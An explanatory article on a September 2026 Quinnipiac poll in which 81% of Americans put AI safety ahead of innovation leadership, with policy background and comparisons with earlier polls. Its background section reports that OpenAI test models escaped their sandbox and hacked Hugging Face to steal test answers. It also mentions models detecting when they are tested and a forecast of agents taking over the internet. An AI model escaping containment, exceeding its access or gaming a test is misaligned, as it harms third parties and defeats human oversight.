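# The Quinnipiac poll in which 81% of Americans put AI safety ahead of leading in innovation

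## What was happening in US AI policy when the poll was taken?

The Quinnipiac University Poll, a survey centre in Connecticut, questioned 1,202 American adults about artificial intelligence (AI) from 24 to 27 September 2026. It published the results on 30 September as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's story on the poll, which ran in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), highlighted the finding that 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation. Over the summer, AI systems had broken into another company's computers, and about two weeks before the interviews, the head of a leading AI company had asked the whole industry to slow down.

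### Who builds frontier AI, and under what rules

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2021. These companies increasingly run their models as agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

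In September 2026, no general federal safety law applied to AI developers. The closest equivalent was an executive order of 2 June, in which President Donald Trump encouraged companies to show new models to government auditors a month before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Trump also wanted the intelligence agencies involved in testing models for cybersecurity weaknesses, but the order did not require sharing or testing. Some states had gone further. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* named transparency measures from California, New York and Illinois. There was a separate dispute over whether Congress should preempt, or override, state laws of this kind.

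### From the Hugging Face breach to a call for a slowdown

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its internal systems. The agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents they were. According to a timeline in Fortune (2026), the attack took place between 9 and 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

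The agents belonged to OpenAI, which on 21 July took responsibility for what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). The company had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on a set of hacking problems. It had loosened their usual refusals to measure the most they could do, and had isolated the test from the open internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the isolation. Looking for the answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, which seemed a likely place to find them, and took them from its database. OpenAI interpreted this as an extreme case of cheating on a test, and believed the models had no wider goal.

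Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, still expected questions about who is liable when a model carries out an attack like this and how well companies contain the models they test. OpenAI later gave details of a two-week pause in training, as Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune's AI newsletter. The harm was small by the standards of large hacks, but the case was alarming because no person had picked the target or ordered the attack.

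About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and got into real computer systems, and both paused some of their testing, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the automation of AI development. AFP reported both in *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), published by The Straits Times.

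Worry about AI was already public when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why on X. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more careful. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI whose abilities exceed those of humans.) He added that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but express the same fear in private.

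Safety researchers had left both companies before, some very publicly. This time, a senior colleague who was staying agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting models to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. According to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he also said that Anthropic has no plan yet. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press, and the first post had over 150 million views two days later.

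Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, which makes it less likely that his warning was a publicity stunt. He also gave fairly specific reasons. He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved and could now detect when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test proves less than it used to. But even a sincere insider can be wrong about the odds, and Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had told a frightened public nothing about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

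Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that most of the September debate was about. It argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, so progress had become drastically faster since about the summer and could exceed anyone's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same faults and more skill could do catastrophic damage, and feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and the essay does not show how he arrived at the six-to-twelve-month range.

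Calls for a pause go back to 2023, and Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argues, there is plenty to study, and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
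- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, the outside evaluators. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and the slowing itself depended on rivals and governments. Bloomberg's story on the poll overstates this commitment by describing him as promising to slow development of the most advanced models. A report that Anthropic had delayed a training effort came only on 30 November, two months after the poll, in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

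Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised it. He agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should police itself at all.

Washington was also divided over who should set the limits. Some people wanted binding rules. In June, Amodei had called for compulsory third-party testing and said the government should be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, according to a Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. Others argued that the United States must regulate AI lightly because strict rules would let China take the lead. Trump opposed a slowdown on this ground, according to the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too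 fast* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations article on Anthropic's warnings has a section headed "Why the AI race can't slow down". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues and forms. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The two camps partly overlapped, since Amodei also feared leaving AI to authoritarian powers and claimed that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

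Quinnipiac began interviewing twelve days after Amodei's essay. It finished two days before Trump announced, on 29 September, that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules, so nobody in the sample was reacting to that agreement. The summer's scares may well have had some effect on the answers, but most of the pessimism about AI in daily life predated them. In the poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure little changed from Quinnipiac's March poll, which was taken before any of these events.

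### A few ideas from polling

Pollsters can ask how important AI safety is without making people choose between it and another goal. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked adults several such questions on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and they could include many of the same people.

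A trade-off question makes people choose between two desirable things. In June the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked registered voters whether the country needs to move quickly on AI, to lead the world, or carefully, to manage the risks; 68% chose carefully and 25% quickly. This kind of question is closer to the choice governments face, though the answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes each side. The firm's wording mentioned a benefit of each option but no drawbacks.

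A poll's margin of error is the range within which its figure would fall, conventionally 95 times in 100, if the only source of error were the chance of who was sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is at most about 98/√*n* percentage points, or ±2.8 for Quinnipiac's 1,202 adults. The published margin is ±3.5 because it includes the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method increase a poll's statistical uncertainty. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education, which makes the results less precise. The design effect here is about 1.5 (the square of 3.5 divided by 2.8), so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 780 people.

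Margins of error are larger for smaller groups. In AP-NORC's September poll, the margin was ±2.9 points for all 2,140 adults but ±6.6 for the 405 who leaned to neither party. A margin of error also covers only sampling error. Fox News warns in the notes to its poll on AI regulation that the wording and order of questions can also affect results.

Poll results also depend on whether the pollster counts adults, registered voters or likely voters, each a narrower group than the one before. Elon University Poll's *Survey of North Carolina Adults* (2026) reports results for all three groups on a constitutional amendment to require photo identification from every voter. Support was 59% among adults, 62% among registered voters and 65% among likely voters. Opposition also rose, from 21% of adults to 24% of likely voters, because a smaller share of likely voters were unsure. Quinnipiac's AI poll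 sampled adults, so its results can differ by a few points from those of a poll of registered voters even if opinion hasn't changed.

Finally, pollsters differ in how they reach people. In May 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll described its method as a random telephone sample, in which a computer generates phone numbers and live interviewers call landlines and cell phones in English or Spanish. Many other pollsters use an online panel, a pool of people who answer surveys on the web. Some organisations recruit their panels at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center used a panel of this kind for its *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults on AI in June and July. Others take volunteers, as YouGov did for the Elon poll. The margin of error for a volunteer panel requires the extra assumption that, after weighting, volunteers think like people who would never sign up for surveys.

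## What did Quinnipiac ask, and what did people answer?

Press reports paraphrase the trade-off question behind the 81% figure instead of quoting it. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of adults said safety is more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% put innovation first. The other 5% chose neither.

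Bloomberg's paraphrase, in Claims Journal, is that safety should come before "the pursuit of innovation". This is a slightly different choice, because a country can lose its place at the forefront and still innovate a great deal. Some people who would accept second place might object to getting far less new technology. Neither paraphrase mentions China, jobs or money. If the question didn't either, respondents had to decide for themselves what the country would lose by falling behind.

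Few people declined to choose between AI safety and leading in innovation. More than twice as many, 13%, gave no opinion when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in their daily lives. The first question may be easier to answer because it requires a preference rather than a forecast.

### How Quinnipiac reached people

The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described its telephone procedure in the notes to a July survey of registered voters. Dynata, a company that supplies survey samples, generates random phone numbers and spreads them across the regions of the country by area code. Interviewers make at least three attempts to reach each person. On a landline, they ask for the adult with the next birthday so that they don't speak only to whoever usually picks up the phone. Most interviews now take place on mobiles, including 847 of the 963 in July.

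Quinnipiac then weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population in region, gender, age, education, race and type of phone service. It also weights them to match party identification in its own recent polls and the result of the 2024 presidential election. The political weights matter because the president has taken a side on this subject. If Trump's voters had hung up more often than others, Quinnipiac would have given more weight to the Trump voters who stayed on the line.

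Weighting cannot correct for differences in who responds within a group, though. If Republicans who worry about AI were more willing to talk to a pollster than Republicans who don't, the poll would overstate Republican worry, and pollsters couldn't detect the error from census figures. Using a live interviewer may also have slightly raised the share choosing safety, because people tend to give the more respectable answer more often to a person than on a web form, and "safety" probably sounds more respectable than "innovation".

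Quinnipiac University funds all its polls, so nobody with a stake in AI regulation paid for the questions. Its School of Computing and Engineering and its School of Business worked with the pollsters on this poll.

### How precise the 81% is

The published margin of ±3.5 points applies to a result of 50%, where sampling error is largest. Sampling error shrinks as a result approaches 0% or 100%. For a share *p*, the margin is

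3.5 × 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The published margin of error, ±3.5 points, includes a design effect of about 1.5. For a result of 81%, that margin is multiplied by 2√(0.81 × 0.19), or about 0.785, which gives about ±2.7 points. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share of all American adults who would put safety first is probably between 78% and 84%.

The lead of safety over innovation is 67 points, and it has a wider margin than either share, because a person who switches sides changes the lead twice over. For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the same question, the margin on the difference is

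1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n*).

Here *n* is the effective sample size, about 780, rather than the 1,202 people Quinnipiac interviewed. The margin of error is about ±5 points, so the lead is probably between 62 and 72 points.

Chance cannot explain a lead of that size. If exactly half of American adults would choose safety, Quinnipiac's result would be 31 points too high, which is about 17 times the poll's standard error (its typical random error) of about 1.8 points. A biased sample is a more realistic worry, but the bias would have to be extreme to account for the lead. Even if the poll overstated the preference for safety by ten points, 71% would still hold it.

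The overall figure also limits how far men and women can have disagreed. Only 19% of the sample did not choose safety, and men and women each make up about half of adults. Even if that 19% were all the same sex, roughly six in ten people of that sex would have chosen safety.

The total is weaker evidence about each party, because parties are smaller groups. In July, 27% of the voters Quinnipiac polled called themselves Republicans. If the share was similar in September, Republicans could have split evenly between safety and innovation only if they accounted for at least 11 of the 14 percentage points for innovation, which is possible but unlikely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that worries about AI crossed party lines in the AP-NORC poll, which began on the same day as Quinnipiac's.

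Each age group is also too small for the total to show much about its views. Young adults aren't necessarily the most enthusiastic about AI. In its March survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs.

### Guardrails, standards and the pace of development

Quinnipiac's headline for the September release featured two other results, on concern about human survival and support for independent safety standards. The table compares the main two-sided questions, with the margin recalculated for each leading answer.

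| Subject of the question | Leading answer | Opposing answer | Margin on the leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI systems | Important: 91% | Not important: 7% | ±2.0 |
| Requiring independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support: 86% | Oppose: 9% | ±2.4 |
| Safety or staying at the forefront of innovation | Safety: 81% | Innovation: 14% | ±2.7 |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Little or none: 74% | Some or a lot: 24% | ±3.1 |
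| Future AI as a possible threat to human survival | Concerned: 73% | Not concerned: 25% | ±3.1 |
| Effect of AI on daily life | More harm: 53% | More good: 34% | ±3.5 |
| Which is the greater worry | People using AI to do harm: 52% | Autonomous agents doing harm: 33% | ±3.5 |

Quinnipiac found that 91% of people called guardrails important, with 74% calling them very important and 17% somewhat important. This is the largest figure and probably the least informative, because "guardrails" is a general word for limits on AI systems, and Quinnipiac did not tie it to a particular law or mention any downsides. Someone who wants a federal licensing agency and an executive who wants companies to write their own rules could both call guardrails important. At least 5% of the sample must have called guardrails important and still preferred staying at the forefront of innovation, since only 9% did not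 call guardrails important.

The question on independent safety standards is more useful to a legislator, because it describes a policy and a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI developers to meet these standards "even if it slows down AI development", and people supported the idea by 86% to 9%. They did not have to say who should write the standards or what should happen to a model that fails. Still, the standards would be mandatory, unlike the agreement that Trump announced the day before the poll's release. Under that agreement, according to Bloomberg, companies voluntarily accept outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls. Some of the 86% might have been satisfied with a voluntary agreement like this.

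They might also have doubted that companies would keep to it. When asked how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies, 45% said not at all, 29% not so much, 21% some and 3% a lot. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, commented that "the industry needs to give people a reason to welcome AI." The distrust also makes the support for independent standards easier to understand, since people who don't trust a company's leaders have a reason to want someone else to set its safety rules. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a separate release on registered voters, found that the preference extends to candidates for office.

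On the pace of development, Quinnipiac offered four options and asked which came closest to what people thought American AI companies should do:

- 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated.
- 47% chose to slow down.
- The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. Bloomberg counted only the stop and slow-down answers as favouring less speed, so the other two were presumably for keeping the present pace and for going faster.

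Although 81% put safety ahead of leadership, only 30% chose a halt, and that halt would end once someone could evaluate the systems. If Quinnipiac put both questions to the whole sample, at least 51% (81 − 30) chose safety without choosing a halt. The most popular answer was close to what Amodei had proposed, but respondents probably weren't simply following his lead, since few people trust AI executives.

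Support falls from 91% for guardrails to 86% for standards that may slow development, 81% for safety over leadership and 77% for slowing or stopping. Increasing drawbacks may explain part of the fall, but each question also asked about something different, and people who like guardrails might dislike a slowdown for reasons unrelated to those drawbacks. Differences in wording alone can also move answers by a few points. The small size of the fall is more interesting than the order of the results, because it shows that adding a mild and rather vague drawback did not lose much support.

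### What people meant by safety

The trade-off question, as reported in the press, did not define safety, so respondents could have been thinking of fraud, hacking, weapons or human extinction. Their answers to the poll's other questions give some idea of which dangers they had in mind.

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might sensibly be somewhat concerned, so the result shows that a large majority takes the possibility seriously, but not that 73% expect it to happen.

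Fear of extinction alone doesn't explain the preference for safety either. Even if the 38% of respondents who were very concerned about human survival all put safety first, they would make up less than half of the 81% who did. At least 43% of the sample chose safety without being very concerned about survival.

When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion. The 19-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about ±6 points. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, stressed this gap in his comment on the results.

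This is a little surprising after a summer in which the most famous incident involved agents that nobody had told to attack Hugging Face. Perhaps people have more experience of criminals than of runaway software. Respondents also had to choose the greater worry, so many of the 52% may be worried about agents too. The 81% includes many people whose main fear is humans misusing AI. Some safety measures address that fear directly, such as refusing requests for help with hacking, while others, such as keeping a model inside its test environment, are aimed more at the risk of AI acting on its own. The majority for "safety" doesn't show how people would divide money or attention between the two.

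In September, 72% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre (a building that houses the computers AI runs on) in their community, up from 65% in March. If the March poll was about as precise as the September one, the margin of error on the change is between four and five points, so the seven-point rise is probably real. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely moved. Bloomberg attributes the backlash against data centres to rising electricity prices, which people can notice whether or not they have a view about superintelligence.

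### The 69% who want to stay ahead of China

Bloomberg also reports that 69% agreed on the importance of staying ahead of China. This is again a paraphrase, and it suggests that Quinnipiac asked how important this was without making people choose between it and another goal. Trump's supporters could cite this figure against a slowdown as readily as safety advocates cite the 81%.

Both majorities contain many of the same people. Imagine the sample as 100 adults. Safety came first for 81 of them, which leaves 19 who did not choose it. Now suppose that all 19 said it was important to stay ahead of China. The poll found 69 people who said so, and the other 50 can only have come from the 81 who chose safety. In general, the smallest possible overlap between two answers is the sum of their shares minus 100:

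81 + 69 − 100 = 50.

So at least half the sample put safety ahead of leading in innovation and also said that staying ahead of China was important. Rounding could lower this minimum by up to a point, and the calculation assumes that Quinnipiac asked everyone both questions. The overlap could be as high as 69%, if everyone who said staying ahead of China was important also chose safety. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 56%.

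The overlap is even larger as a share of each group, so the public isn't divided into a safety camp and a China camp. At least 72% of people who wanted to stay ahead of China (50 out of 69) also put safety first, and at least 62% of people who put safety first (50 out of 81) also wanted to stay ahead of China.

The views of respondents in the overlap are compatible. A respondent can want the United States to beat China and still refuse to take serious risks to do it, just as a parent can think it important that a child does well at school and still put the child's health first.

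The two questions also differ in what people would give up or protect. Being at the forefront of innovation means more than being ahead of China, so the country could advance more slowly than it might and still keep that lead. People who agree with Amodei that the American lead would survive a coordinated slowdown would see no conflict between their two answers. Others may never have considered whether their answers conflict, since nobody had asked them to choose.

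The poll therefore doesn't show what these people would do if they had to choose, and Bloomberg calls it "unclear" how they rank competition with China against AI safety. In AP-NORC's survey from the same week, Ortutay and Sanders report, slightly less than half of adults called it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. The figure for China is well below Quinnipiac's 69%, but Quinnipiac may have counted milder answers, as it did when it included "somewhat important" in its 91% for guardrails. AP-NORC's figures suggest that control of AI matters to more people than competition with China, but they don't show which goal a person would give up.

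Only people who chose safety and did not call staying ahead of China important gave answers that clearly favour safety over beating China, and they make up between 12% and 31% of the sample. Another 50% to 69% chose safety but also called staying ahead of China important, so they could go either way if asked to choose directly between the two. Most of them might well stay with safety, but the answers to Quinnipiac's two questions are also consistent with a majority for beating China.

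## Did earlier polls find the same preference?

Americans already put safety ahead of speed by a similar margin in 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That year Gallup found that 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, one point below Quinnipiac's 81% for safety over leading in innovation. Most pollsters who have asked a similar trade-off question since then have found between 68% and 81% support for safety, though two found less than 60%. None of these questions mentions China. Pollsters who do name it, as Fox News did in December 2025 and Change Research did in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, ask people to risk something more specific than slower progress.

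### The polls of 2025

Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded in 2021 to help the United States stay competitive in AI and other new technologies. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain" rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. The think tank had little reason to hope for this answer, so the result is harder to dismiss than the same figure from a group that campaigns for regulation.

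Gallup's question was a fair test because each option came with a drawback, but the wording leaned slightly towards safety. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that the alternative is to remove them, although the United States had no general AI safety law. The mention of data security may also have attracted people who worry about their privacy but have never thought about runaway AI. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

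Many Americans also wanted both safety and American leadership in AI before 2026. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. By the same arithmetic as for Quinnipiac's two majorities, at least 59% of adults (80 + 79 − 100) must have given both this answer and the safety answer.

Almost all of Gallup's respondents (97%) wanted AI safety to be subject to some rules, but they agreed much less about who should write them. Fifty-four percent wanted the government to set the rules, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company make its own. (People could evidently pick more than one answer.) On testing, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. So there is also a precedent for the 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents who favored independent safety standards.

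The Harris Poll got a similar result in a survey for Axios that didn't mention rules or the government. It polled 2,123 adults in May 2025, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time with AI and avoid mistakes, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly and accept mistakes. The shares total 100%, so respondents probably had no "unsure" option.

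Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, got a much smaller majority. The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online for it on 6–11 September 2025 and asked which of two things was more important. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives the options as follows:

- "To have more government oversight, even if it means slower AI progress": 54%.
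- "To have faster AI progress, even if it means less government oversight": 23%.
- Unsure: 23%.

Among the 1,700 registered voters in the sample, oversight did slightly better, with 57% to 24%. Surprisingly, a group that favours regulation got one of the lowest figures, which counts against the suspicion that sponsors simply get the answer they pay for. The option probably lost some support because it mentioned government. In the same survey, 76% said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. At least 22% of adults (76 − 54) therefore wanted proof of safety but did not choose more government oversight if it meant slower progress.

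The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, also surveyed American adults in 2025. It found 73% in favour of "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% in favour of an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe. The first figure is consistent with the findings of pollsters with less of a stake in the issue. The second is more than double the 30% who chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll a year later, which also offered a slowdown as an option.

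### The polls of 2026

In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, 80% said AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest and 19% said it should promote innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes a partisan slant less likely. About three-quarters of the voters spoke to a live interviewer, so the method was fairly close to Quinnipiac's.

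The choice was a little different, though. "The public interest" can cover jobs, privacy and electricity bills as well as safety, and someone who wants no regulation has no natural answer to a question about what regulation should aim for. Voters also didn't see protection as a task for the government alone. 51% thought the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 54% said the same of the tech industry.

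The next month, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters. The institute is a nonprofit that TIME says advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, and it uses its polls to press for laws. Its *New Polling*, on a January 2026 survey, quotes an official of the AI Policy Network as concluding that "we need AI legislation now". The June survey drew volunteers from online panels and had a margin of error of ±4.2 points. The institute published the full wording of its questions, so readers can judge them.

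In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 68% of respondents preferred a formal review of AI models before release, and 20% preferred light-touch oversight, under which companies test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong. Respondents were first told that some government officials had warned that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, while others thought the most advanced models might need a safety review like the one for new drugs.

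Another question found a larger majority, with 78% for mandatory safety measures and 8% for no regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". That is true of the question on drug-style review, but the question on mandatory safety measures told voters that the measures would help prevent bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, and mentioned no drawbacks, so the 68% is the better figure to compare with Quinnipiac's.

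The institute also asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful systems. Voters preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Many people would therefore accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules, but would choose rules over a ban. This may also explain the 64% support for a pause that the Future of Life Institute found.

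The Hugging Face breach was public by August, but polling from that month shows no sign of a surge in support for safety. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% is well below the share who favored protecting the public interest in Fox News's May poll, but strict regulation is a more demanding choice, so the comparison doesn't show that support fell.

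*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15–16 September, a few days after Amodei's essay. Asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure, with a margin of error of ±4.0 points. This is perhaps the closest earlier question to Quinnipiac's, although it mentioned no drawback to either answer.

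Whoever commissioned this survey left their name off the results. The description of the sample matches the one in the AI Policy Institute's June toplines almost word for word, including the "web panels" and the weighting for attention checks. The institute, or a firm that polls for it, is the most likely source, but the resemblance isn't proof. A campaign group's involvement would matter less here than usual, because the question is too short to leave much room for slanted wording.

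CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported a poll on the pace of AI rather than a choice between safety and innovation. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances, which would be a good reason not to want a complete stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing down to stopping.

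### What changed in Quinnipiac's own polls

Quinnipiac does not appear to have asked about safety and innovation before September 2026, so there is no earlier Quinnipiac figure to compare with the 81%. Its releases on AI from April 2025 and March 2026 include no such question, and neither does the list of repeated questions that Quinnipiac University (2026) published with the March results. Quinnipiac did repeat other questions about AI, and the answers show which opinions were changing.

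| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |
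| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| I can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% | +1 |
| AI affects my daily life a lot | 21% | 21% | 0 |

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025 and reported a margin of error of ±2.5 points. That matches the formula for a simple random sample exactly, so it seems to leave out the design effect. The poll of 19–23 March 2026 interviewed 1,397 adults and had a margin of ±3.3 points, which included the design effect. If the design effect was about the same in both polls, the April margin was really about ±3.1 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes larger than roughly 4.5 points. The first four changes in the table are well above that. The rise in demand for regulation is just above it, and the last three rows show no clear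 change.

Many more people came to expect harm from AI during that year, while support for more regulation, already held by a large majority, hardly changed. Much of the new pessimism seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion. The share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7 and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Experience with AI didn't reassure people much, since pessimism grew even as the share who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. The figure for daily life barely changed between March and September 2026, so the large shift came before the summer's events.

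### Whether 81% is a new level

Some polls offer an "unsure" option and others push people to choose, which makes the raw figures hard to compare. One solution is to count only the people who chose a side. If *s* is the share choosing safety and *i* the share choosing speed or innovation, safety's share of those people is *s*/(*s* + *i*). For Quinnipiac this is 81/95, or 85%. The calculation assumes that the undecided would split the same way as everyone else, which may be wrong, but it keeps support for safety from looking lower merely because a poll let people say they didn't know.

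In a 2023 Ipsos survey, 75% thought unchecked development of AI was a bigger risk than government regulation slowing it down, while 21% thought the opposite. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the survey in its collection of American polls on AI.

| Poll | Safety side | Speed or innovation side | Safety's share of those who chose | Democrats and Republicans choosing safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
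| Ipsos, 2023, as listed by AI Impacts | 75% | 21% | 78% | not given |
| Gallup, 2025, from Vigers and Lall | 80% | 9% | 90% | 88% and 79% |
| Harris for Axios, May 2025 | 77% | 23% | 77% | not given |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 54% | 23% | 70% | not given |
| Fox News, May 2026, from Balara | 80% | 19% | 81% | 83% and 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, drug-style review | 68% | 20% | 77% | 76% and 64% |
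| Narrative Strategies, June 2026 | 68% | 25% | 73% | not given |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | 59% | 25% | 70% | not given |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 76% | 12% | 86% | 80% and 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 81% | 14% | 85% | not given |

The 81% matches what Gallup found in 2025 and Fox News found in May 2026. Among people who chose between the two, 70% to 90% chose safety in polls before the breach, and 70% to 86% did in polls after it. If the summer of 2026 had turned the public against fast development, the last three rows should stand out from the others, and they don't. The Ipsos result suggests that a large majority already preferred safety by 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the subject familiar.

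A smaller rise is still possible. No pollster in the table asked the same question twice, and the questions differ enough to hide a change of five or even ten points. Support also had limited room to grow once four in five people chose safety. The same people might hold the view more strongly than in 2025, which a question with only two answers would not measure.

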